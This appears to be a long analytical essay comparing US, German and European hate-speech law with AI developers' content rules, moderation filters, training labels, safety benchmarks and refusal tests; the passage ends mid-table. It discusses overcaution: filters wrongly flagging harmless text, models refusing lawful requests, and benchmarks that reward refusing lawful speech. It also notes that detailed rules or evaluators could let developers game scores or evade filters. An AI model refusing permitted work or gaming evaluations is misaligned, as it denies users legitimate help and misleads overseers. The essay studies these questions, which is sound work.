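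Imminence depends on when the words reach a crowd. If a user asks on Monday for a speech to give on Saturday, nothing is imminent on Monday, whatever the speech says, but the same words could be incitement on Saturday if the crowd is angry enough. The word "now" in the attack message does not prove imminence either, because a screenwriter could ask for the same line. The hard case for a chatbot is a user already outside the building with a megaphone, who could commit the crime seconds after receiving the draft. A prosecutor could later use the chat log as evidence of intent.

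European courts also consider timing, but sometimes for a different purpose. In *Erbakan v. Turkey* (2006), prosecutors had waited four years and five months to charge a politician over a speech. The Strasbourg Court doubted that the speech still posed a risk after so long, and it considered the delay in judging whether the prosecution was necessary. Under Section 111 of the German criminal code, a public call to attack someone is equally criminal whether the attack is meant to happen today or next month.

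### Which requests can reveal a legal default

A law about publication gives a chatbot little reason to refuse a private request, so a refusal is a precaution against what the user may do later. The useful question is which body of law that precaution resembles.

The attack message and the history lesson cannot show which body of law a model follows by default. All three condemn the published message and allow the lesson, so a model that refuses the first and writes the second is consistent with all of them. Refusing the lesson would show excessive caution, since none of the three requires that refusal.

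The denial essay and the camps list distinguish American from German law most clearly. If a model writes the denial essay for a user who says they will post it in Germany, German law is not its default. A refusal is harder to interpret because it could come from German law or from a cautious company rule.

The expulsion leaflet works the same way but is a less reliable test, because small changes in wording can change the result under German law. The school leaflet is the weakest test of the six, because European courts might rule either way on it and a model might refuse simply because the readers are children.

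Pairs of requests that differ in one legal element would reveal more than any of the six alone:

- The denial essay for posting, and the same essay for the user's private reading. German law distinguishes them, while a company rule about content would probably not.
- The attack message with "now", and the same message with "one day". American law would usually protect the second version, unless it amounted to a threat or to soliciting a particular crime. German law could still punish it.
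- Denial of the Holocaust, and denial of the Armenian genocide. A model following French law on denial would refuse only the first.
- Abusive but unthreatening leaflets about Jews and about Muslims. English law on stirring up hatred sets a lower threshold for the leaflet about Jews.

If a model treats both requests in a pair alike across many different wordings, it is probably not following the law that distinguishes them. Varying the wording is necessary because a single refusal may come from one word that triggered a filter.

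## What developers' written rules say about hateful content

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and France's Mistral forbid hateful content in their published rules. xAI, which makes Grok, has no such rule. For most of the six requests, the five companies forbid more than American law does and roughly as much as German law, but their rules on hate don't cite either country's statutes.

### OpenAI's ban on hateful content

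OpenAI has the most detailed rule. In its Model Spec of October 27, 2025, it tells the model not to generate hateful content targeting protected groups. It lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc." Hateful content includes slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes".

Judged as a statute, the rule has few conditions. An insult can break it without urging anyone to act, even if harm is neither likely nor imminent, the user doesn't want to stir up hatred, and nobody else will read the text. The rule's word "demeans" is close to "disparage", the word in the trademark law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Matal v. Tam*.

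German law is narrower too, because Section 130(1) covers an insult to a group only if it attacks human dignity. French law comes closest to OpenAI's rule because it makes insulting a group an offence in itself, but only if the insult is public.

The rule also covers insults to one person. OpenAI's example is a user who taunts a boy at school for being gay and wants ideas for new taunts. The model should decline and offer jokes that put nobody down. A German prosecutor would probably treat such taunts as ordinary insults rather than Volksverhetzung.

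The Spec lets users ask for mockery of themselves, but its ban on hateful content overrides that rule, so consent makes no difference. A gay comedian who wants insulting jokes about his own sexuality would apparently be refused. The Slants, the band that won *Matal*, might also be refused, since the Spec bans slurs and has no exception for people reclaiming them. A reclaimed slur arguably does not "target" the group, but the text doesn't settle the point.

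The first Model Spec, from May 2024, had only a default encouraging kindness and discouraging hate, not the ban. OpenAI had adopted the present wording by February 2025 and has revised the document several times since. According to its release notes, the revision of August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That might affect a question that assumes Holocaust denial is true, such as how the Allies faked the gas chambers, but the change is not specifically about hateful content.

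OpenAI rewrote the Spec more extensively on October 29, 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) goes through the published list of changes, which includes new guidance on context and human oversight and the removal of most advice on style, but nothing on hateful content. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red line" principles unchanged and the order of authority much the same. The ban has therefore probably survived, although OpenAI may have edited its wording or examples without listing the change. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI as saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

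### Discussing an opinion and arguing for it

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which presented the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that no idea was "inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model did not cause significant harm. The Spec's matching section, "No topic is off limits", treats refusal to discuss a controversial subject as an agenda in itself. Its example is a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre that the model should answer in full.

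Reason's *OpenAI*, a post published the next day, quoted this announcement and observed that the Spec was "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral", quoting as evidence the bans on hateful content and on supporting violent extremism. This is plainly right in the American legal sense. The model may write a leaflet praising Islam but not one demeaning Muslims, and Justice Scalia objected to this kind of one-sided rule in *R.A.V.* OpenAI has no legal duty to be neutral, so the observation matters mainly as a check on the company's statements about intellectual freedom.

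OpenAI's defence depends on the word "discussion". A user can ask what Holocaust deniers believe, why historians reject it, and whether denial should be a crime, but cannot get a leaflet denying the Holocaust. "No topic is off limits" is also only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Model Spec, while the ban on hateful content is a root-level rule and overrides the guideline when they conflict.

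The distinction is harder to maintain because, under another rule, the model should argue for opinions on request, generally presenting "perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". In one example, which OpenAI labels a request to argue for a violent extremist, the user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer makes the argument, citing achievements such as industrialisation, and also mentions the millions of people who died under his policies.

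Some readers will find that reminder sensible, and others will think it weakens the argument they asked for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a post about an earlier study of chatbots, raised the general worry that programs designed to refuse some outputs might "subtly shade" the ones they produce. Readers can at least see the caveat in the Stalin example, whereas a deliberately weak argument would be much harder to detect.

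The root-level rule on extremism forbids content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas promoting violence. Under this rule, a model should refuse to write a pamphlet meant to convince young people to join ISIS, even with a disclaimer. American law would protect much of this material, unless the user wrote it in coordination with ISIS.

The Spec has no example about Hitler. A model that wrote the Stalin essay but refused one about Hitler might seem to be following Section 130(4), which covers only praise of Nazi rule, though the reason might instead be that its developer expected the Hitler essay to cause more outrage.

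### What counts as educational

OpenAI's exemption for critical, analytical or educational contexts applies only if the answer does not "endorse or legitimize" the hateful material. In one example, a user asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, identifies it as propaganda and explains that it dehumanises Jews. The answer that OpenAI marks as a violation gives the same quotation and adds only that the slogan was common at the time.

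Under German law, whether the material can be used depends on the purpose. A teacher can show pupils a Nazi poster without comment and ask them to work out its message, because the exemption for teaching covers the whole lesson. A model that followed the Spec strictly might not give the same teacher ten quotations without commentary for a worksheet, because the critical framing would come later, in the classroom. This outcome is not certain, since the teacher could explain the plan and the model could add a short introduction.

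Another example concerns conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Under the Spec, a model commits a violation if it refuses to write a paragraph arguing that the practice is outdated and harmful. The Spec has no example of a request for the opposite argument, but OpenAI's rule on presenting perspectives would probably allow a defence of the counselling at issue in *Chiles v. Salazar*, as long as the text didn't demean gay or transgender people. The example's heading calls the practice "pseudo-scientific", which suggests that the model would also point out the lack of evidence.

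### Two advertisements for a roommate

The Spec includes two requests for an advertisement seeking a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active". One adds "No white people" and the other adds "No parents". Under the Spec, the model should write the first advertisement without the racial exclusion and explain that including it would be discriminatory. It should write the second as requested, and refusing would violate the Spec.

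American housing law does not separate the two advertisements in this way. The Fair Housing Act bans advertisements that discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or "familial status". Congress added familial status in 1988, mainly to protect families with children under 18. A parent whose adult children have left home would not qualify, but most readers would take "No parents" to exclude people who would bring a child. If the Act applies to these advertisements, both are probably illegal.

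It may apply to neither. In 2012 a federal appeals court in California ruled in favour of Roommates.com, a website that let people filter roommates by sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the Act does not cover choosing a roommate, partly because government control over that choice would raise constitutional problems. Judges in Brooklyn do not have to follow the ruling because they are outside that court's territory, and New York's state and city laws add their own rules.

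A company copying the Fair Housing Act's rule on advertisements would have refused both advertisements or written both. OpenAI seems to have relied instead on a list of traits familiar from hate-speech policies, which always include race but rarely parenthood. Race has additional protection under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which forbids refusing to rent to someone because of race and does not mention children, but that law would not explain why OpenAI accepts the second advertisement.

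The Spec may be looser than American law here, which is unusual. If the "No parents" advertisement is illegal in Brooklyn, OpenAI's approved answer also breaks another root-level rule, which bars the model from helping with illicit behaviour.

### When local law changes the answer

The Spec requires the model to comply with applicable law, which may depend on where the user and the developer are. If local law forces the model to leave something out, the model must state in each response what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself.

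Such a notice would be unusually good evidence that a law had shaped an answer. But OpenAI promises one only for omissions that go beyond the Spec's own limits, so the broader a company's own rules are, the less often its users will learn what the law requires. OpenAI already bars most of what Section 130 punishes. The model can therefore refuse the request for a Holocaust-denial leaflet in Munich without mentioning German law, and a user in Ohio should get the same refusal.

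A notice would be more likely where local law forbids something that OpenAI permits. The Bundesrat's proposal to punish denial of Israel's right to exist could create such a case. An essay arguing that Israel should be replaced by a single state for Jews and Palestinians need not demean anyone, and the rule on presenting perspectives would normally allow it. If the bill became law and OpenAI barred its model from writing such an essay in Germany, the Spec would require the model to tell German users why. OpenAI could also decide to keep allowing the essay, since the proposed offence concerns what people say in public.

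Local law can also affect an answer through the rule on illicit behaviour. The model should refuse help when a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else. A user in Munich who says she will post text that German law forbids has indicated such a purpose. Under the Spec, however, the model should never ask about intentions to decide whether to refuse. Whether the model treats her plan as illicit could therefore depend on how much she volunteers and whether it knows which country she is in.

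According to thezvi, the October 2026 version's explanation of what root-level rules are for puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law and less on preventing physical harm. He considers this a change for the worse. For hateful content, the change makes it more important whose law is "applicable".

### Anthropic's two constitutions

Anthropic took several of its early rules for Claude from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They were part of a "constitution" it published in 2023, a list of principles for use in training that also drew on sources such as Apple's terms of service. A model compared two possible answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle from the list, and Anthropic used those choices to train Claude.

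Anthropic copied some of its model's principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under one, the model should prefer the answer that is least discriminatory on grounds such as language, religion, political or other opinion, national or social origin, property and birth, a list that nearly matches Article 2 of the Declaration. Another favours freedom of thought, expression and religion. This does not place Anthropic on the American or the European side, because the Declaration protects freedom of opinion and expression in Article 19 and protects people against incitement to discrimination in Article 7, without explaining where one protection ends and the other begins.

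In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with Claude's constitution, a much longer document that mostly explains reasons. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties or generating sexual material involving children, but hateful speech is not one of them.

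Claude is therefore supposed to use judgement, weighing values that include access to information, political and religious freedom, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. It should also consider how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether people could easily get the same material elsewhere. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Most people who ask what Holocaust deniers argue are probably curious, worried or doing homework, but someone who asks for a denial leaflet to hand out at a rally has shown that they want to spread the material.

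This method is closer to the Strasbourg Court's balancing than to *Brandenburg* or OpenAI's flat ban. But the Court publishes its reasons, which later applicants can cite, whereas a refused user gets at most a few sentences. Relying on judgement also makes the outcome harder to predict. A reader of the constitution alone could not say with confidence whether Claude should write a mild version of the school leaflet.

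Claude's constitution refers to the law in one provision related to hateful content. Claude should not help the business deploying it to discriminate illegally against users on the basis of protected characteristics, even if the business instructs it to. The provision assumes that some law defines illegal discrimination, but does not specify which country's.

### The 2025 audit of usage policies

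Most developers say less publicly about hate than OpenAI does, so outsiders have to rely on terms of service and usage policies. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) examined those of eight companies, collected in May and June 2025, for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. They judged the documents by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows limits on expression only if they are clearly stated, serve a legitimate aim and are necessary. They considered the First Amendment the strongest protection for speech but impractical as a global standard, since it protects speech that many other democracies forbid.

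The auditors tested the policies' clarity using four questions that a United Nations expert had proposed for internet companies. They checked whether each policy specified whom it protects, why the company restricts hate speech, what content it bans, and which users are exempt. No company did well. Only Mistral precisely listed the groups it protects. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral received credit for giving some detail about the content they banned, though the auditors called this a generous reading. No company clearly explained its reasons or exempted users such as journalists.

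The auditors next looked for a stated aim and evidence of necessity. None of the companies with a hate-speech policy named the legitimate interest behind it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI met the necessity test only because their technical reports and public statements described efforts to reduce needless refusals; their policies did not analyze necessity.

OpenAI failed all four questions on clarity. This result doesn't reflect its Model Spec, because the auditors assessed rules for users rather than instructions for models. The Spec lists protected groups and exempts educational contexts, although the "etc." in its list would probably have lost it the point for naming groups. OpenAI's rules for users are also narrower than its rule for the model. Its October 2025 usage policy forbids harassment, threats and "hate-based violence", but has no general ban on demeaning language.

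xAI scored 11 out of 16 for its terms and policies, ahead of Anthropic with 7 and OpenAI, Google and Mistral with 4 each. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues were measuring freedom for users, so a company with no rule on hate speech could not lose points for having a vague one. Users can therefore learn very little from xAI's high score about what Grok will refuse.

thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, gives a good reason for wanting a more detailed document, which is that it shows whether a company intended a particular response. If Google's model refused the school leaflet, a reader of Google's short policy could not tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

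### Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI compared with the law

Anthropic's usage policy, as the auditors quote it, forbids customers from promoting "hateful behavior" or discriminatory practices. Its list of protected attributes includes race, religion and sexual orientation, and ends with "any other identifying trait". Read literally, that phrase would protect groups such as bankers and football supporters. The policy is otherwise narrower than OpenAI's model rule, because it covers promoting hatred or discrimination, not every insult. It therefore doesn't cover a user who asks for a hateful text only to study it.

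Google forbids "hatred or hate speech" without defining either. It may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The auditors found this provision too vague to count as an exemption. YouTube, Google's video service, has long used the same four categories, so it is a likelier source for them than the German exemption for teaching, research and art, which they slightly resemble.

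Meta's usage policy for its Llama 4 models most closely resembles American law. It forbids harassing or abusing individuals and groups, and separately forbids discrimination in employment, credit, housing and essential services. American civil-rights law regulates much the same areas. The "No white people" advertisement would clearly fall under the housing provision, but an essay attacking white people might not break the policy.

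Mistral's usage policy forbids promoting hate or discrimination based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. French law does not list caste, so Mistral did not simply copy it. The company's terms of service seem closer to French law. They forbid content that incites "hate, violence, or discrimination" against people because of their origin, ethnicity, religion and other traits. Article 24 of France's 1881 press law lists the same three harms, and its list of grounds also begins with origin and ethnicity. Mistral's wording may well come from French law, but the resemblance could be a coincidence, since international treaties use similar phrases.

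xAI's terms warn users that Grok may respond with "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". Its acceptable use policy tells users to obey the law and forbids promoting serious harm to human life. A racist essay that calls for no violence breaks neither instruction in the United States.

The table applies these rules to the six requests. It shows what the rules appear to forbid, which may differ from what the companies' models do. "No rule" means only the general duty to obey the law applies.

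| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Denial essay | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Probably forbidden | No rule |
| B. Expulsion leaflet | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | No rule |
| C. School leaflet | Probably forbidden, even if mild | Unclear if mild | Unclear if mild | Unclear | Unclear if mild | No rule |
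| D. Camps list | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | No rule |
| E. Attack message | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| F. History lesson | Allowed with critical framing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The companies whose rules probably forbid the Holocaust denial essay are stricter than American law and in line with German law. But their passages on hate do not mention denial, so a reader has to infer the ban by reasoning, as the Strasbourg Court did in *Garaudy*, that denial defames Jews. That reasoning is persuasive for most denial essays but less certain for one in a dry academic tone. Mistral, a French company, also relies on general words about hate, even though France has a specific offence of denial.

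The expulsion leaflet calls for religious discrimination, which Anthropic and Mistral expressly forbid users to promote. Under OpenAI's rules, its model should refuse to advocate interning people for their religion, and expelling them is hard to distinguish from that. All three companies are stricter than American law. They may also be stricter than German law, because a German court would look for a lawful reading of an ambiguous leaflet and a company doesn't have to. OpenAI would also object to the leaflet as political campaigning, which its usage policy forbids.

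OpenAI also forbids the model to write material designed to manipulate the political views of a particular demographic group, and its examples include posts aimed at people aged 18 to 25 in Great Britain. The school leaflet about homosexuality and society could fall under this rule even if its language were mild, and so could a leaflet persuading the same pupils to support same-sex marriage. A refusal on this ground would be neutral between viewpoints, unlike a refusal under the ban on hateful content. It would also be stricter than American law, and possibly than the Convention.

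OpenAI uses the camps list as an example of hateful content, so its rule almost certainly covers it. The rule is much stricter than *Brandenburg* and slightly stricter than German law, because it applies even if only the user ever sees the list. Anthropic's and Mistral's policies also don't require a risk to the public peace.

All six companies' rules forbid the attack message without requiring proof that the crowd would act, so they are stricter than American law and similar to Section 111 of the German Criminal Code. A screenwriter who wants the message for a film has a stronger case for getting it under all six sets of rules, because writing a character's speech differs from promoting an attack.

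The company rules and the three bodies of law agree on the history lesson, although a lesson made up only of quotations might not meet OpenAI's requirement of critical framing.

xAI's position on the first four requests is close to American law, but only for users in the United States. Its instruction to obey the law means that a user in Ohio may publish the denial essay under xAI's terms and a user in Munich may not. The companies with broader bans treat both users alike.

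## How social-media rules, training labels and filters shape the default

The broad bans in most developers' rules resemble Facebook's and YouTube's rules more than any statute. Those companies had been deciding which hateful posts to remove for more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot can end up following their standards, or those implied by its training labels and filters, without anyone at its developer choosing a legal standard.

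### American lawyers and the first platform rules

For *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed the people who had set up content moderation at YouTube and Facebook. She found that lawyers trained in American free-speech law oversaw the early policies at both companies and at Twitter. Nicole Wong, who took charge of YouTube's policies after Google bought the site in 2006, had practised First Amendment law. Her team left lawful videos up unless they broke a site rule.

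The site rules already restricted more speech than American law did, though. Wong's team removed a video of Saddam Hussein's corpse as gratuitous violence but kept one of his hanging for its historical value. Facebook's policy staff told Klonick that they had tried not to adopt American law wholesale. She writes that a sense of corporate responsibility and the need to keep users also influenced the platforms, and either could justify removing speech that no American government could ban.

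One of her interviewees, Dave Willner, wrote the first draft of Facebook's internal rules, about 15,000 words long. He later led trust and safety at OpenAI until 2023. His career shows one way content-moderation habits could reach a chatbot developer, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Facebook.

Platforms' hate-speech rules grew much broader. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023) describes how Facebook first banned "singling out" people for their identity, then banned "attacks", which was arguably narrower, and later expanded the rule. The Future of Free Speech also found that the average number of protected characteristics across eight platforms had more than doubled since 2010, with some companies adding caste, pregnancy or veteran status. Early rules mostly banned promoting hatred, while later ones also covered stereotypes, conspiracy theories and curses. Stanford Cyber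 Policy Center's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* describes the platforms as largely converging on bans on attacks against people with listed traits. OpenAI's rule for its models works the same way.

Facebook kept its American vocabulary during this growth. Meta's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019) reproduces a speech in which Zuckerberg explained free expression partly through First Amendment history, including *Schenck*. Facebook still let users deny the Holocaust then. It banned denial in October 2020, and Zuckerberg said that data on rising antisemitic violence had changed his mind. Facebook thus went from allowing the Holocaust-denial leaflet, as American law does, to banning it, as German law does, without saying that it was adopting German law.

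### Meta's loosening in January 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back its hate-speech rules on January 7, 2025. It renamed the "hate speech" rules "hateful conduct" and deleted a statement that such speech creates an environment of intimidation (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Users may now call gay people mentally ill (Fortune, 2025), but they still may not deny the Holocaust. The change log in Meta's *Hateful conduct* shows that the company also deleted its express bans on saying "I hate" a group, comparing women to household objects, and claiming that men are superior to women.

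Meta argued that people should be able to post what they can say on television or in Congress. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the company was applying this standard selectively, mainly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Meta's comparison is to American public life, but its revised rules remain far stricter than American law. They forbid calls to exclude a group ("No X allowed!") and arguments for imprisoning its members, so a user could not post the camps list. Someone posting the *Vejdeland* leaflets could keep a claim that homosexuality is abnormal but would have to remove the passage linking it to paedophilia.

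Meta uses the word "imminent" only in its rule on attacks against beliefs and institutions, such as attacks on Islam rather than on Muslims. To decide whether such a post could cause imminent harm, the company considers elections, conflicts, recent violence against the group and the speaker's position. The Strasbourg Court weighs similar facts. Meta does not consider imminence for attacks on people. It offers a separate removal form to European users who think a post breaks their country's law.

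These rules govern posts, so changing them does not necessarily change a chatbot. If a developer trained a filter on labels that annotators made under Meta's stricter rules, the filter could keep applying those rules after Meta dropped them.

### From a guideline to a refusal

A model acquires its line on hate speech in several steps, starting with a written guideline that tells people how to label texts. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) reproduces a guideline built around "assault on human dignity", almost the phrase in Section 130(1). Its example is a post by someone who recalls using ethnic slurs in the 1950s, says that everyone laughed, and complains about political correctness. The guideline also counts text that expresses negative sentiment towards a group by invoking history or politics. Germany's Constitutional Court requires a denial of people's equal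 worth as human beings, which is much harder to find in that post. Because the wording is so similar, a developer could use these labels and wrongly believe that it had adopted a European idea of dignity.

People or models then apply the guideline to thousands of texts. The rules they use for doubtful cases can affect the labels as much as the definition does. Annotators for *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, are instructed to set their own views aside and treat truly ambiguous content as benign. German courts also look for a lawful reading of an ambiguous statement, but they do so to protect free expression, whereas AILuminate's guidance is meant to resolve edge cases and make annotators more consistent.

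The labels can shape the chatbot directly through a reward model, a program that scores its answers during training. Annotators commonly compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model learns a score r for each answer, so that the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If annotators prefer a refusal to a finished Holocaust-denial leaflet nine times in ten, the refusal should score about 2.2 points higher. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score does not record whether the annotators thought the leaflet illegal, found it offensive or were following a company rule.

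Developers can also use labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories such as "hate" and "not hate" and can filter requests or answers. Berezin and colleagues point out that developers also use such classifiers to remove texts from the data on which a model first learns language. A chatbot trained on few denial texts might write a poor denial essay without refusing the request.

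A trained system generalises from its examples to requests that no annotator saw, so it will have a default for the mild school leaflet even if its developer never discussed that case.

### What a change of wording does

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested how much the definition of hate speech affects a model's classifications. They collected 20 definitions, none of them a statute: 13 from research, three from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, two from official documents, and two written by ChatGPT and Gemini. They split the definitions into 14 elements, recombined most of these, and had three small open models classify 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. Their measure, macro-F1, averages a model's performance on hateful and non-hateful texts, and 100 means full agreement with the dataset's labels.

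The choice of definition had its clearest effect on Mistral, on a dataset of deliberately difficult examples. Mistral scored 56.1 with no definition. Two of the definitions differed only in their last element. Mistral scored 53.0 with the one that exempted attacks on a person's ideas, opinions or personality, and 62.2 with the one that instead explained that hate can be implicit, as in irony or stereotypes.

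The best wording differed between models. On HateCheck, a set of artificial test sentences, the additions that gave Mistral its best score (81.7) gave Llama 3 its worst (76.0). Llama 3 did best there without any definition (84.8), though Melis and colleagues suspect that its training data included the test.

Exemptions reduced some errors but increased others. With no definition, Mistral misjudged 34.8% of the harmless sentences that look hateful, and a definition containing an exemption cut this to 23.3%. But its error rate on hateful sentences with disguised spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. With a definition that explained implicit hate instead, that rate was 19.8%. A developer that borrowed a legal exemption for opinions might therefore let through more abuse that the law still punishes.

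The scores measure agreement with labels, so a higher score does not mean a stricter or more lawful filter. Melis and colleagues left out the element that refers to laws because they were not testing legal knowledge. Their results therefore don't show whether a model would follow Section 130 if its instructions quoted it. Larger, newer models may also respond differently.

### What commercial filters remove and miss

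For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial filters between March and August 2024. One was OpenAI's, which they describe as the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT. Another was Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Newspapers use Perspective on reader comments, and researchers use it to measure toxicity in language models.

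The table shows their results for two datasets. HateXplain consists of short, mostly explicit posts, while SBIC contains more implied hate and stereotypes. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of harmless texts that the filter marked as hateful, and "missed" is the share of hateful texts it let through.

| Filter | HateXplain: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed |
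|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

OpenAI's filter flagged two-fifths of the harmless posts in one dataset and missed more than half of the hateful ones in the other. Hartmann and colleagues traced many of the errors to words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews", which raised a text's score even in neutral sentences. In a third dataset, Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews, half of which were harmless. The filters also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies to bigotry, and to miss insults that named no group or used friendly words.

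A filter with these tendencies could block the history lesson because it quotes slurs and names Jews repeatedly, even though American and German law both allow the lesson. It could also pass a Holocaust-denial essay written in a dry academic tone, though German law punishes Holocaust denial, and neither result would come from a view about free speech.

Most filters return a score, and the business using the filter decides how high the score must be before the system blocks a text. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful text but also blocks more harmless text. No threshold corresponds to a legal test, because the score estimates how annotators would label the text, not whether a court would convict its author.

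Some of the recorded errors may come from disputed labels. When the researchers reread a sample of texts that OpenAI's filter had supposedly flagged by mistake, they judged about a tenth to be hateful. The companies may also have improved their filters since 2024.

### What counts as "hate" in safety taxonomies

A safety taxonomy is a list of types of harm that developers use to test models and train filters. Under AILuminate's "Hate" category, an answer fails if it would "demean or dehumanize" people for their sensitive personal characteristics. OpenAI's rule for its models uses the same two verbs. Demeaning people for their profession, politics or criminal record is allowed.

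The definition does not mention imminence, intent, publicity or the likelihood of harm. Ghosh and colleagues state that their taxonomy classifies content and was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm. Annotators may use the user's request as context, but a demeaning answer fails whether the user planned to publish or delete it. There are exceptions for education, documentary material and characters in stories. American law could not punish most of what the category covers, and Section 130(1) would apply to only part of it.

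MLCommons nevertheless offers the hate category as a minimum for "all models in all regions", and expects some companies to be stricter. Testers may leave out sexual content where it poses no problem for a product, but the standard doesn't let them leave out hate. A developer that wants a good grade, on a scale from Poor to Excellent, therefore has a reason to make its model refuse to produce speech that is lawful in the United States. MLCommons now offers the safety tests in French and Chinese too, but the benchmark applies the same policy in every language, so the French version doesn't test whether a model follows French law.

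*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) drew on law for its protected groups, citing pages on protected classes from the American employment-discrimination agency, the California Senate and Acas, a British workplace advisory service. These pages concern discrimination, such as refusing to hire someone because of race, and do not set a threshold for punishing speech. This early version of the benchmark also divided exclusion into social, political and economic types. Meta's platform rules use the same three types, which suggests borrowing, though both could have used a common source.

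Once a taxonomy exists, other developers can adopt it without reconsidering these choices. Meta trained Llama Guard 4, a filter that other companies can add to their products, on categories based on the MLCommons taxonomy, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. The standard list in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes category S10 only as "Hate", so it also omits imminence, intent and publicity. A business can substitute its own description. A German company could include the elements of Section 130, but it would have to test whether the filter applied them correctly.

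*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a smaller filter that groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven. The paper gives comparable and citable results as its reason for using a public standard. That is a good reason to share a taxonomy, but it is unrelated to whether the taxonomy draws the line on hate in the right place.

### What private guidelines and data conceal

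Developers of leading chatbots generally do not publish their full labelling guidelines or training data, so outsiders cannot know whether annotators had to consider any country's law, how they handled a case like the mild school leaflet, or which labels led a model to refuse it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a developer deliberately chose where to draw a particular line or inherited it from a dataset.

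Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not explain in detail how their filters define hate speech in practice. Perspective disclosed more, including where its training data came from and how to choose a threshold.

Companies have some reason for secrecy, since people could use the details to evade a filter. MLCommons keeps its evaluator models and their training data confidential so that developers cannot use them to get a perfect score without making their chatbots safe. But it publishes its definitions and its guidance for annotators. A chatbot developer could also publish its definitions and guidance while keeping its examples private.

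Developers could also make individual decisions easier to trace. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single question "Is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, such as whether a text targets a protected group. A language model answers them, and a simple decision tree turns the answers into a label, so a reader can see which answer determined the label. On familiar datasets, the method was usually less accurate than conventional training, but its performance held up better on new ones.

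Even if a developer disclosed everything it knew, that might not show where its standard for hate speech came from. If it used another company's model to label its data, it adopted that model's standard, and it may never have seen the instructions behind the labels.

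## What models refuse in tests

Developers publish so little about training that outsiders learn about a chatbot's defaults mainly by sending it requests and counting how many it refuses. In published tests, some models refuse far more requests than others. But the tests provide very little evidence of whether a model follows American or European law, because most of the requests concern speech that both allow.

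### Lawful requests on controversial subjects

Besides auditing usage policies, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent the same 64 requests to each of eight models between August 26 and September 10, 2025. They chose subjects that people openly argue about, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments and whether Europe's colonial past is to blame for poverty today. They left out anything illegal or likely to create legal liability. They asked for arguments supporting a position in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did what they asked and added counterarguments.

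The table shows the share of requests each model accepted. The last column gives the overall result for the same company's model in February 2024, when the researchers used fewer requests.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Company's 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
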